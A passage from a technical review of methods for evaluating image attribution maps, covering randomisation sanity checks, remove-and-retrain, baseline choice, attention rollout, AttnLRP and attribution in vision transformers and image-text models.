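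The scores are also weaker evidence for methods that optimise them. Møller and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to produce maps, using a loss they derive from the insertion score. High insertion scores are therefore unsurprising, as they are for the region searches described earlier. The method also passes a test it was not trained on, which randomises the classifier's weights, and that result is more informative.

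### Randomising the network

A map can look sensible without depending on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran photographs through an edge detector, a fixed filter that needs no training, and got pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps. They proposed two tests to identify methods with this problem.

The weight test compares a network's original map with the maps it produces as its learned weights are replaced with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input. The label test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. A faithful map should change substantially in both tests.

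Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, the maps from the two failing methods stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how similarity was measured. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs changed, so the correlation between signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The choice of measure mattered for Grad-CAM too. On Inception v3, structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two images are, stayed about as high for Grad-CAM's maps as for those of the two methods that failed.

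*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a useless method can score very well on the weight-randomization test. Structural similarity depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero for unrelated random noise. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore score close to the best possible result. Gradient maps are noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

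Binder and colleagues also dispute that a faithful map should change completely when layers are randomised. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more of the original computation. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated.

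In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticise the choice of images. Photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, often show one centred object. A random network may respond to that object because there is little else in the picture, so its map can resemble a correct one.

Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between the many existing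 methods.

Researchers still use the weight-randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that, on two networks, the local edge patterns in LIME's maps from before and after randomisation had a correlation of about 0.86, although their pixel rankings had little in common. LIME computes its superpixels from the image alone, so their borders remain in the map whatever the weights are.

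### Removing pixels and retraining

As with occlusion maps, a falling score in the deletion test may only reflect how much the altered picture differs from the network's training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

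Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), takes this into account. Researchers compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further its accuracy falls, the better the map's score. This takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 1,350 networks to evaluate 18 methods on three datasets at five levels of removal, with five networks for each combination.

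Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages many noisy maps, did worse than a single map and took much more computation. Only two methods clearly beat the random ranking. One was a version of SmoothGrad that squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other was VarGrad, which takes their variance.

However, the map explains the original network, not the new one. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on water, and its map correctly marks the water. Once the water has gone, a new network can learn to recognise hulls, and its accuracy may hardly fall, so the faithful map would get a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence can delay the fall, so they measure accuracy at several levels of removal.

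ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of every photograph in the bird dataset CUB-200. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when they removed pixels scattered at random, but only 28% when they removed a random rectangle of the same size. The rectangle therefore got a far better ROAR score, even though neither choice depended on the model.

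Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a variant of ROAR, from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, meant to reduce such distortions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps raised their scores to about the level of Grad-CAM's. A coarse method's good ROAR score may therefore reflect the shape of its map more than its faithfulness.

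### Data with known causes

Researchers can come closer to knowing what a correct map would show by constructing the data themselves. In Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, a network can reach high accuracy only by using the picture that determines the label, so a faithful map has to mark that picture. This guarantee is weaker when accuracy is lower, and accuracy in that experiment was about 77%. The test also doesn't establish which parts of the picture a faithful map should mark.

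*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests attribution maps at the level of parts, using a dataset of synthetic birds from which a researcher can remove one part at a time. If the class score drops sharply when the beak is removed, the network depends on the beak, and a faithful map should assign it high importance. This drop is easier to interpret than one caused by covering part of a photograph with a grey square, because the altered image still shows a complete scene, with a beakless bird.

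CLEVR-XAI pairs rendered scenes of simple shapes with questions and treats the objects each question concerns as the correct region. This is a weaker standard than removing a part and measuring the effect, because the network might use some other cue to reach the answer. Nishankar and colleagues therefore list the benchmark as a test of localisation, not of faithfulness. Another problem with all synthetic tests is that a method may work on rendered scenes but fail on photographs, which contain more varied and more redundant evidence.

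### Localisation scores

The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel of a map falls inside a box a person drew around the object. A method's score is the share of images in which it does. The energy-based version divides the attribution inside the box by the map's total attribution. If 30 of 40 units of attribution fall inside, the score is 0.75. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) uses the object's exact outline instead of a box and calls the ratio relevance mass accuracy. *On Thin Ice* (2025) used a hit rate and a similar ratio to check whether maps for a wildlife-monitoring model fell on the animals.

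Large boxes make high scores too easy to get. If the box covers 60% of the picture, a random pixel lands inside it 60% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues used outlines instead of boxes and found that the high scores of CAM-type methods were largely due to this effect.

Even an exact outline of the object shows only where a person would look. For the classifier that recognised boats by the water, a faithful map would score near zero on localisation, while a misleading map of the hull would score near one. Localisation therefore measures plausibility unless there is separate evidence that the model uses the object. In practice, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that some maps from the final layer of a ResNet-18 did well on deletion despite poor localisation.

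Comparisons between models have the same ambiguity. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) finds that larger models do not consistently score better on localisation measures. Their maps may be no more accurate, or the models may rely more on the background.

### Stability under small changes

A map that changes completely when the image changes imperceptibly is hard to rely on. Max-sensitivity measures this by adding small random changes δ to an image x and recording the largest resulting change in the map E:

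max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

Avg-sensitivity takes the mean instead of the maximum. Low values are not always a good sign, because a method that returned the same map for every image would score zero. The SmoothGrad experiments also showed that a network's gradient can change sharply between two nearly identical images, so a map that accurately represents the gradient has to change sharply too.

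In another test, researchers add a constant to every pixel and adjust the network to cancel it, so that all outputs stay the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classes any change in the map as unwanted sensitivity. Integrated gradients can fail this test if the baseline image stays black, because the method multiplies by the difference between the image and the baseline, and the shift changes that difference.

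Testing with random changes to the image may miss the worst case, and an attacker can search for changes that alter the map but not the prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* provides guarantees for individual pixels that no change up to a given size can switch them between important and unimportant. In its experiments, LRP and RISE gave the best balance of robustness, localisation and deletion scores.

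### Conflicting results and the choice of baseline

The main objection to these tests is that they disagree. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues and did no better than chance under ROAR. But it passed Yona and Greenfeld's version of the randomisation tests, and it clearly outperformed both plain and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred copies.

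Some disagreement between the tests is reasonable because they measure different things. Deletion tests whether the highlighted regions are necessary for the score, insertion tests whether they are sufficient, and randomisation tests whether the map depends on the model's weights. It is more troubling when one test's results depend on its baseline, meaning whatever replaces the hidden pixels.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed so much between baselines that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the baseline. Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. Insertion may therefore mostly measure how quickly restoring pixels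 in the order given by the attribution map makes the picture recognisable to the network again. On a vision transformer, the insertion rankings were also somewhat unstable.

Even for a linear classifier, the best attribution ranking depends on how the test changes the pixels. If the score is S = x₁ + 3x₂, with pixel values x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 0.8 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 0.6. The best deletion ranking therefore puts x₁ first, as occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients with a black baseline all do. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂, so the best ranking puts x₂ first, as gradient maps and SmoothGrad do.

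Picard and colleagues present a general version of this argument that uses added noise instead of darkening. Their noise is always positive, which would raise the score for positive weights, so the argument needs noise that lowers pixel values. The point still holds, because the effect of such a shift depends only on the weights, while the effect of setting pixels to zero also depends on the pixel values.

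In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to rank attribution methods more consistently. In the four-patch example, the difference is 0.275 for the water-first patch ranking and −0.275 for its reverse. Picard and colleagues tried the combined score with 12 methods and ten baselines and found the method rankings as unstable as before. They attribute the earlier success to baselines that removed little information.

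A generative model can fill the hidden area with more realistic scenery, but it can also restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them, the generative model will probably replace the hidden snow with more snow. The classifier can then still use snow to recognise the husky, so a map that faithfully highlights the snow gets a poor score.

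Picard and colleagues instead compute a baseline for each network by optimising an image until the network's second-to-last layer outputs values as close to zero as possible. These baselines removed information more effectively than the fixed ones while staying closer to the training data. However, the optimisation may not find the best image, and scores are harder to compare between networks because each network has a different baseline.

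Other researchers accept that scores depend on the baseline and limit their claims accordingly. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) interprets its scores as faithfulness under one particular way of altering images. *MambaLIFT* (2026) chose the average colour as its main baseline in advance, tested on 1,000 images not used for tuning, and repeated the evaluation with a blur. Choosing in advance matters because, as *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows, seemingly innocent changes to the settings can alter the outcome considerably. That paper recommends ranking methods across many settings.

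Random maps are a useful control. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that one faithfulness check failed to distinguish them from the maps of real attribution methods. Another common measure, faithfulness correlation, tests whether the drop in the network's score when random sets of pixels are hidden matches the total attribution of those pixels. Nishankar and colleagues found that it hardly distinguished between the methods they compared. A method that beats both a random map and an edge detector under several baselines probably highlights regions that matter to the network's output. A small lead over a similar method under a single baseline is much weaker evidence.

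## What changes in vision transformers

Most of the methods described so far were designed for CNNs. Occlusion and RISE work on any classifier because they need only its outputs. Others rely on parts of a CNN that a vision transformer (ViT) lacks, so they fail on a ViT or measure something different.

### Where the assumptions of CNN methods fail

Class activation mapping relies on the class score being a weighted sum over the positions of the last feature maps. A ViT instead computes class scores from the class token alone, so changing a patch token after the last layer has no effect on any score. The gradients that Grad-CAM would average at the patch tokens are therefore all zero, and the map is blank.

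Users therefore have to apply Grad-CAM further back in the network, and have chosen different places. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) used the class token's attention weights over the patches in the last layer as the feature map. This version did worse than the raw attention weights in all the paper's image tests. Nishankar and colleagues used the patch tokens that enter the last layer, and the map's highest point fell inside the object's bounding box in 93% of images. Results for "Grad-CAM" on a ViT can therefore come from quite different methods.

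The class token collects its information through attention, which is harder to divide into contributions than a convolution. Each token supplies a query, a key and a value, which are vectors that the layer computes from the token with learned matrices. With these vectors as the rows of Q, K and V, and d as the length of a query, the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) and O = AV

Each row of A contains one token's attention weights. A convolution multiplies image features by weights that stay the same for every image, but here both A and V depend on the image. A patch can therefore affect the output through its value or through its matching score. The softmax also makes each patch's weight depend on the other patches' scores. If two patches have equal matching scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. Raising one score by 1 changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27, so the other patch loses influence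 even though it hasn't changed.

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, can become extremely unstable on vision transformers. It weights each position by a ratio of higher-order derivatives, assuming that the class score is a linear sum of the feature maps. Nishankar and colleagues argue that the instability arises because the ratio's denominator can come close to zero when attention links all the patches. In their test on 100 images, the median max-sensitivity was 0.19 on the CNN ResNet-50 and 2.03 on the transformer ViT-B/16, where the worst image reached 523. On Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to small windows, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

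### Attention rollout

The simplest alternative is to display the attention weights themselves, but in late layers each token already mixes information from many others.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured this problem in a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and compared the drop in the correct answer's probability with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

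Their method, attention rollout, traces the weights back to the input. For each layer l, it averages the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix Wₗ and mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the skip connection. It then multiplies the layers together:

Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I and R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

Take two tokens and two identical layers with attention W = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.2, 0.8]]. Mixing in the identity gives A = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.1, 0.9]], and multiplying A by itself gives

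R = [[0.5875, 0.4125], [0.165, 0.835]]

The first row shows that, under rollout's assumptions, about 41% of token 1's final content comes from token 2. This share is the sum of two routes. Information can move from token 2 to token 1 in the first layer and stay there in the second, which contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. It can also stay in token 2 in the first layer and move to token 1 in the second, which contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. In a ViT, the map is the class token's row, with the patch values arranged in the patches' original grid.

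Rollout raised the correlation in the last layer of the verb model from 0.29 to 0.71. But on a sentiment classifier, its correlation with input gradients was only 0.13, versus 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow from each input token. It matched the gradients slightly better, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

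Nothing in the rollout formula refers to a class, so the map is the same whichever class the user asks about. A simplified example shows what this leaves out. Suppose a photograph has one patch showing a hull and another showing a man, and a single attention layer feeds the class scores directly. Each patch contributes its attention weight times the effect of its value on the score:

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect on "boat" | Contribution to "boat" | Effect on "person" | Contribution to "person" |
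|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Man | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 4 | 1.6 |

Rollout halves the weights to account for the skip connection and returns 0.3 for the hull and 0.2 for the man. It returns the same numbers for "person", although the hull lowered the score for that class. A patch with a high attention weight would still appear on the map even if its value had no effect on either score. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also describes this weakness.

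Researchers still use rollout for narrower purposes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps it as the method closest to how the transformer itself routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout scores only as measures of propagation through attention, which can differ from what happens to the tokens.

### Weighting attention by class

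Chefer and colleagues made the map depend on the class. They start by using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to give each attention weight a relevance. They multiply this relevance by the gradient of the class score with respect to the same weight, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Āₗ = I + meanₕ (∇Aₗ ⊙ Rₗ)⁺

Here Rₗ contains the relevances and ∇Aₗ contains the gradients, while ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. Multiplying the matrices Āₗ across layers, as in rollout, gives the map.

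Chefer and colleagues change the LRP step in two places, rescaling the relevances so that their total stays constant. The first is the skip connection, which adds two signals. When these nearly cancel, the basic LRP rule assigns them huge relevances of opposite sign, as it did with the contributions of 10 and −9.9 earlier. The second is the product AV, where the basic rule gives the full relevance to each of A and V, which doubles the total.

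They tested the method on ViT-Base with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, averaging accuracy as they masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels. When they masked the highest-ranked pixels first, average accuracy was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for raw attention, where lower is better. When they masked the lowest-ranked pixels first, it was 54.2%, 53.1% and 45.6% in the same order, where higher is better. The method therefore had a modest advantage over rollout, of 3.1 percentage points in the first test and 1.1 in the second.

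It also comes mostly from the relevance and gradients in the last layer. Using that layer alone gave 18.0% on the first test, so tracing the weights through all the earlier layers added only about one percentage point.

### Relevance through the whole transformer

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that a relevance multiplied by a gradient is no longer a relevance. An attention weight's relevance is often close to the weight times its gradient, so multiplying by the gradient again comes close to squaring the gradient. If the gradient were exactly squared, evidence against the class would appear on the map as evidence for it.

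AttnLRP goes back to dividing the class score itself, as the original LRP does, and adds rules for transformer operations that CNNs lack. Each output of the product AV is a sum of terms, each an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP divides the output's relevance among these terms in proportion to their size, then splits each term's share equally between the weight and the value.

In the boat example, the terms are 1.2 for the hull and −0.2 for the man, which add up to a score of 1.0. The hull's attention weight and value therefore receive 0.6 each, and the man's receive −0.1 each, which also add up to 1.0. Shapley values with a baseline of zero would split each product equally too, because a product is zero when either factor is zero.

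The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass back through the softmax. If xᵢ is the matching score of patch i, sᵢ its attention weight and Rᵢ the relevance of that weight, the matching score receives

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Suppose the matching scores are 0.405 for the hull and 0 for the man, which produce the weights 0.6 and 0.4. The relevances of the weights, 0.6 and −0.1, add up to 0.5. The hull's matching score receives 0.405 × (0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.12, and the man's receives 0. The remaining 0.38 goes to a hidden constant and does not reach any patch. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs cannot be responsible for all of its output.

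However, a drawback of the rule is that the attribution depends on how the network computes its output, as with the two equivalent networks in the discussion of LRP. For example, adding 1 to both matching scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the hull's share to 0.42 and the man's to −0.30.

At the normalisation steps between layers, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. Relevance also has to pass through the small networks that process each token separately, a step that early versions of LRP for transformers left out, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

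Achtibat and colleagues scored the maps on ViT-B/16 by the area between two curves, one produced by hiding the least relevant patches first and the other by hiding the most relevant first. AttnLRP scored 6.19, against 4.71 for a Shapley-based method, 1.54 for integrated gradients, 1.31 for rollout and 0.01 for random maps. The ranking may depend on what replaces the hidden patches, since Picard and colleagues found combined scores of this kind unstable.

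The new softmax rule explains little of this gain on this ViT. An older version of LRP, which passes no relevance through the softmax, scored 2.53. Its score rose to 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues switched the ordinary linear layers to the γ-rule. The γ-rule reduces noise by favouring positive contributions, but users have to tune it. The softmax rule matters more in some language models.

### Relevance carried by position

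*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers, including AttnLRP, ignore the relevance that belongs to the position vector a ViT adds to each patch. This breaks LRP's conservation rule, because the patch's content and its position should each receive a share of the relevance.

Their correction, PA-LRP, calculates both shares and adds them to the patch's score. Other transformers encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer, and for these PA-LRP collects the relevance of the rotations layer by layer.

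Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on three sizes of DeiT, a ViT trained with less data. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, average accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher with PA-LRP. When they masked the most relevant first, PA-LRP did worse in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points. Its maps matched object outlines slightly better, with pixel accuracy 0.5 to 1.8 points higher, but this is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness.

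Maps of the position share alone covered whole objects more evenly than AttnLRP's maps. Bakish and colleagues suggest that the position maps capture spatial structure, such as boats usually being on water. But these maps are hard to interpret because the learned position vectors are the same for every image. A high position share shows that a patch's location mattered, but not what the model detected there. The final map also drops all negative relevance, so its scores no longer add up to the class score, even though PA-LRP was designed to restore that total.

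### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient measures of importance. They also shuffled the attention weights of trained models and searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if many sets of weights lead to the same prediction, the actual set cannot faithfully explain it.

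Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation result but criticise how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model has to compute its weights with the same parameters for every text. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it is easy to find other weights that give the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

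Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked to some extent, so models can make similar predictions with different attention. But the alternative weights were usually less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this by giving the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, this model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On medical records of anaemia, the original and alternative weights did equally well.

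Neither side's experiments transfer directly to images, because both used LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text in order, with one attention layer just before the output. ViT-B/16 has 144 attention matrices (12 layers with 12 heads each), with skip connections and other processing between the attention layers. Even if one layer's attention weights explain that layer's output, they explain little about a class score computed many steps later.

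Combining attention weights with gradients seems to help in vision, as it does in text. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes experiments by Serrano and Smith in which attention weights combined with their gradients ranked words better than the weights alone. In the ViT tests by Achtibat and colleagues, adding gradients to rollout raised its score from 1.31 to 2.60. Rollout beats random maps, so attention weights contain some information about importance, but they need information about the class as well.

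Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, still defend attention as a basis for maps. They run rollout separately for each head, keep only values well above that head's average and combine the results. On photographs of Mexican buildings, this filter raised the insertion score from 0.848 to 0.867, and weighting by class gradients raised it further to 0.878. AttnLRP scored 0.552 on insertion, below plain rollout. It did better than rollout on deletion, where lower is better (0.315 against 0.345). The insertion result conflicts with the tests by Achtibat and colleagues, so AttnLRP's lead over rollout is not settled. Differences in tuning or in how the tests hide patches may explain the conflict.

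Ayyar and colleagues also argue that an explanation can be useful to people without being strictly faithful, and they compare their maps with eye movements. That comparison measures plausibility, so it cannot answer Jain and Wallace's objection.

### Do rankings carry over between architectures?

Many newer transformers differ from the original ViT almost as much as the ViT differs from a CNN. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, published in August 2026, tested whether its 13 attribution methods keep their ranking across eight trained networks (backbones). Every network received the same 1,000 images, and each map explained the class that the network predicted for one image.

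Attention rollout and AttnLRP, the two methods built specifically for transformers, ran on only one of the benchmark's seven transformers, ViT-B/16. This is because the other six have no class token that attends to all patches, and AttnLRP has no published rules for their forms of attention.

The table shows Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and VarGrad, the variance-based version of SmoothGrad. "Peak in box" is the pointing-game score, where a random point gets 0.61. "Share in outline" is the share of the map that falls inside the object's exact outline, where a random map gets 0.18.

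| Backbone | How it combines positions | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM++, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in outline | VarGrad, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | attention over all patches | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | attention within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | attention to a shrunken grid | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
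| MaxViT-S | attention in blocks and across a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each backbone and compared the rankings for every pair of backbones. The mean rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated rankings about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. Some of the disagreement may come from near ties, because eight of the eleven methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92.

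Grad-CAM's fall from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is too large for that explanation. EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation, but it still has a 7-by-7 grid of features for Grad-CAM to use. Nishankar and colleagues found that these features vary much less across the grid than Swin-B's, probably because every position receives information from the whole image. A position's score may then describe the feature map correctly but carry little information about the pixels beneath it, so poor localisation would not mean that Grad-CAM had misrepresented the last layer.

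Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of each map fell on the object's exact outline for six gradient and CAM methods, and none exceeded 60%. This limit may not apply to LIME, occlusion or AttnLRP, which they did not measure this way. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones by this measure.

Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.09, compared with 0.93 for AttnLRP and 2.69 for plain gradients. But the peak of its map fell inside the box in only 64% of images, barely above the random level, while AttnLRP reached 83%. Rollout's maps were nearly flat, which probably explains both results, since a map that varies little between patches has little that can change.

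The benchmark does not establish which method is most faithful. Faithfulness correlation did not distinguish between the methods. A second measure hides pixels in ranked order and compares the drops in the model's score with the attributions. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 but −0.093 on MaxViT-S, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). The benchmark also removed the signs of the attributions in all the maps, so evidence against a class counted the same as evidence for it. This puts signed methods such as AttnLRP at a disadvantage.

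Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, which matters most for the stability scores. VarGrad's average max-sensitivity of 73.5 on Swin-B, for example, came largely from a few extreme images. The backbones also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture and model size. The software also affected the results. When the researchers repeated the Grad-CAM stability test on ViT-B/16 with their own minimal implementation and 100 images, average max-sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94.

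## Attribution in models that match or fuse images with text

When a model takes both an image and a text, some of the evidence for its output comes from the image, some from the text, and some only from the combination. For example, a photograph of a red boat is evidence for the answer "red" only if the question is about the boat's colour. An attribution map over the image alone doesn't show this, because it attributes the combined evidence to the image.

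Suppose a model's score for "red" is 0 with neither input, 0.5 with the photograph alone, 0.5 with the question alone and 3 with both. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, divide such a score into an image term, a text term and an interaction term, which is

interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

Here the interaction is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2, so two-thirds of the score depends on having both inputs. Separate maps over the image and the words would count this interaction twice, as occlusion does with two regions. Hiding either input alone lowers the score by 2.5, so the two drops add up to 5, more than the full score of 3.

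### Tracking relevance between words and image regions

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, adapted their 2020 method for ViTs to models that combine modalities. The 2020 method multiplies attention matrices from layer to layer, which works when all tokens form one sequence. LXMERT has separate sequences for words and image regions, so the new method keeps four relevancy matrices:

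| Matrix | What it records | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Rⁱⁱ | what each image token has drawn from each image token | identity |
| Rᵗᵗ | what each text token has drawn from each text token | identity |
| Rᵗⁱ | what each text token has drawn from each image token | zero |
| Rⁱᵗ | what each image token has drawn from each text token | zero |

The starting values reflect that, before any attention, each token contains only itself.

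At every attention layer, the method first combines the heads into one matrix:

Ā = meanₕ (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

This is the same average over heads as in the 2020 method, but it uses the attention weights A instead of their LRP relevances. This substitution changes average accuracy in the masking tests on ViT-Base by less than half a percentage point.

When text tokens attend to each other, the updates are

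Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā Rᵗᵗ and Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + Ā Rᵗⁱ

Rᵗⁱ changes too because words that mix with each other also pass on the image content they already hold. When text tokens attend to image tokens, the updates are

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + N(Rᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā N(Rⁱⁱ) and Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā Rⁱᵗ

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The change to Rᵗᵗ covers text content that had already entered the image tokens and now returns to the text. Image tokens follow the same rules with t and i exchanged.

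The normalisation N subtracts the identity matrix, divides each row of the result by its sum and adds the identity back. Chefer and colleagues use it because multiplying by gradients tends to make the entries small, and they want the content a token has absorbed from other tokens to count as much as its own.

Take an image with two patches and a text with one token. In the image's self-attention layer, patch 1 draws on patch 2, so Ā = [[0, 0.5], [0, 0]] and

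Rⁱⁱ = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]], which N turns into [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

(A row with nothing absorbed stays at zero before N adds the identity back.) The text token then attends to the patches with Ā = [0.3, 0.1], which gives

Rᵗⁱ = [0.3, 0.1] × [[1, 1], [0, 1]] = [0.3, 0.4]

Patch 2 gets 0.1 for the information that reached the text from it directly and 0.3 for the information that reached the text through patch 1. The cross-attention weights alone would have ranked patch 1 first.

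Patch 2 ranks above patch 1 in this example only because of the normalisation. Without it, patch 2 would get 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.25, less than patch 1. N rescales every row to sum to 1, so patch 2 would still get 0.4 if patch 1 had drawn on it with a value of 0.01 instead of 0.5. The method can therefore exaggerate a weak exchange between patches.

In LXMERT, the class token is one of the text tokens, so its row in Rᵗⁱ serves as the image map and its row in Rᵗᵗ as the word map. Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 questions about photographs. They removed image regions or words in ranked order and averaged the accuracy.

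| Method (LXMERT) | Regions, lowest first (higher is better) | Regions, highest first (lower is better) | Words, lowest first (higher is better) | Words, highest first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-matrix method | 63.2 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
| 2020 method | 61.5 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
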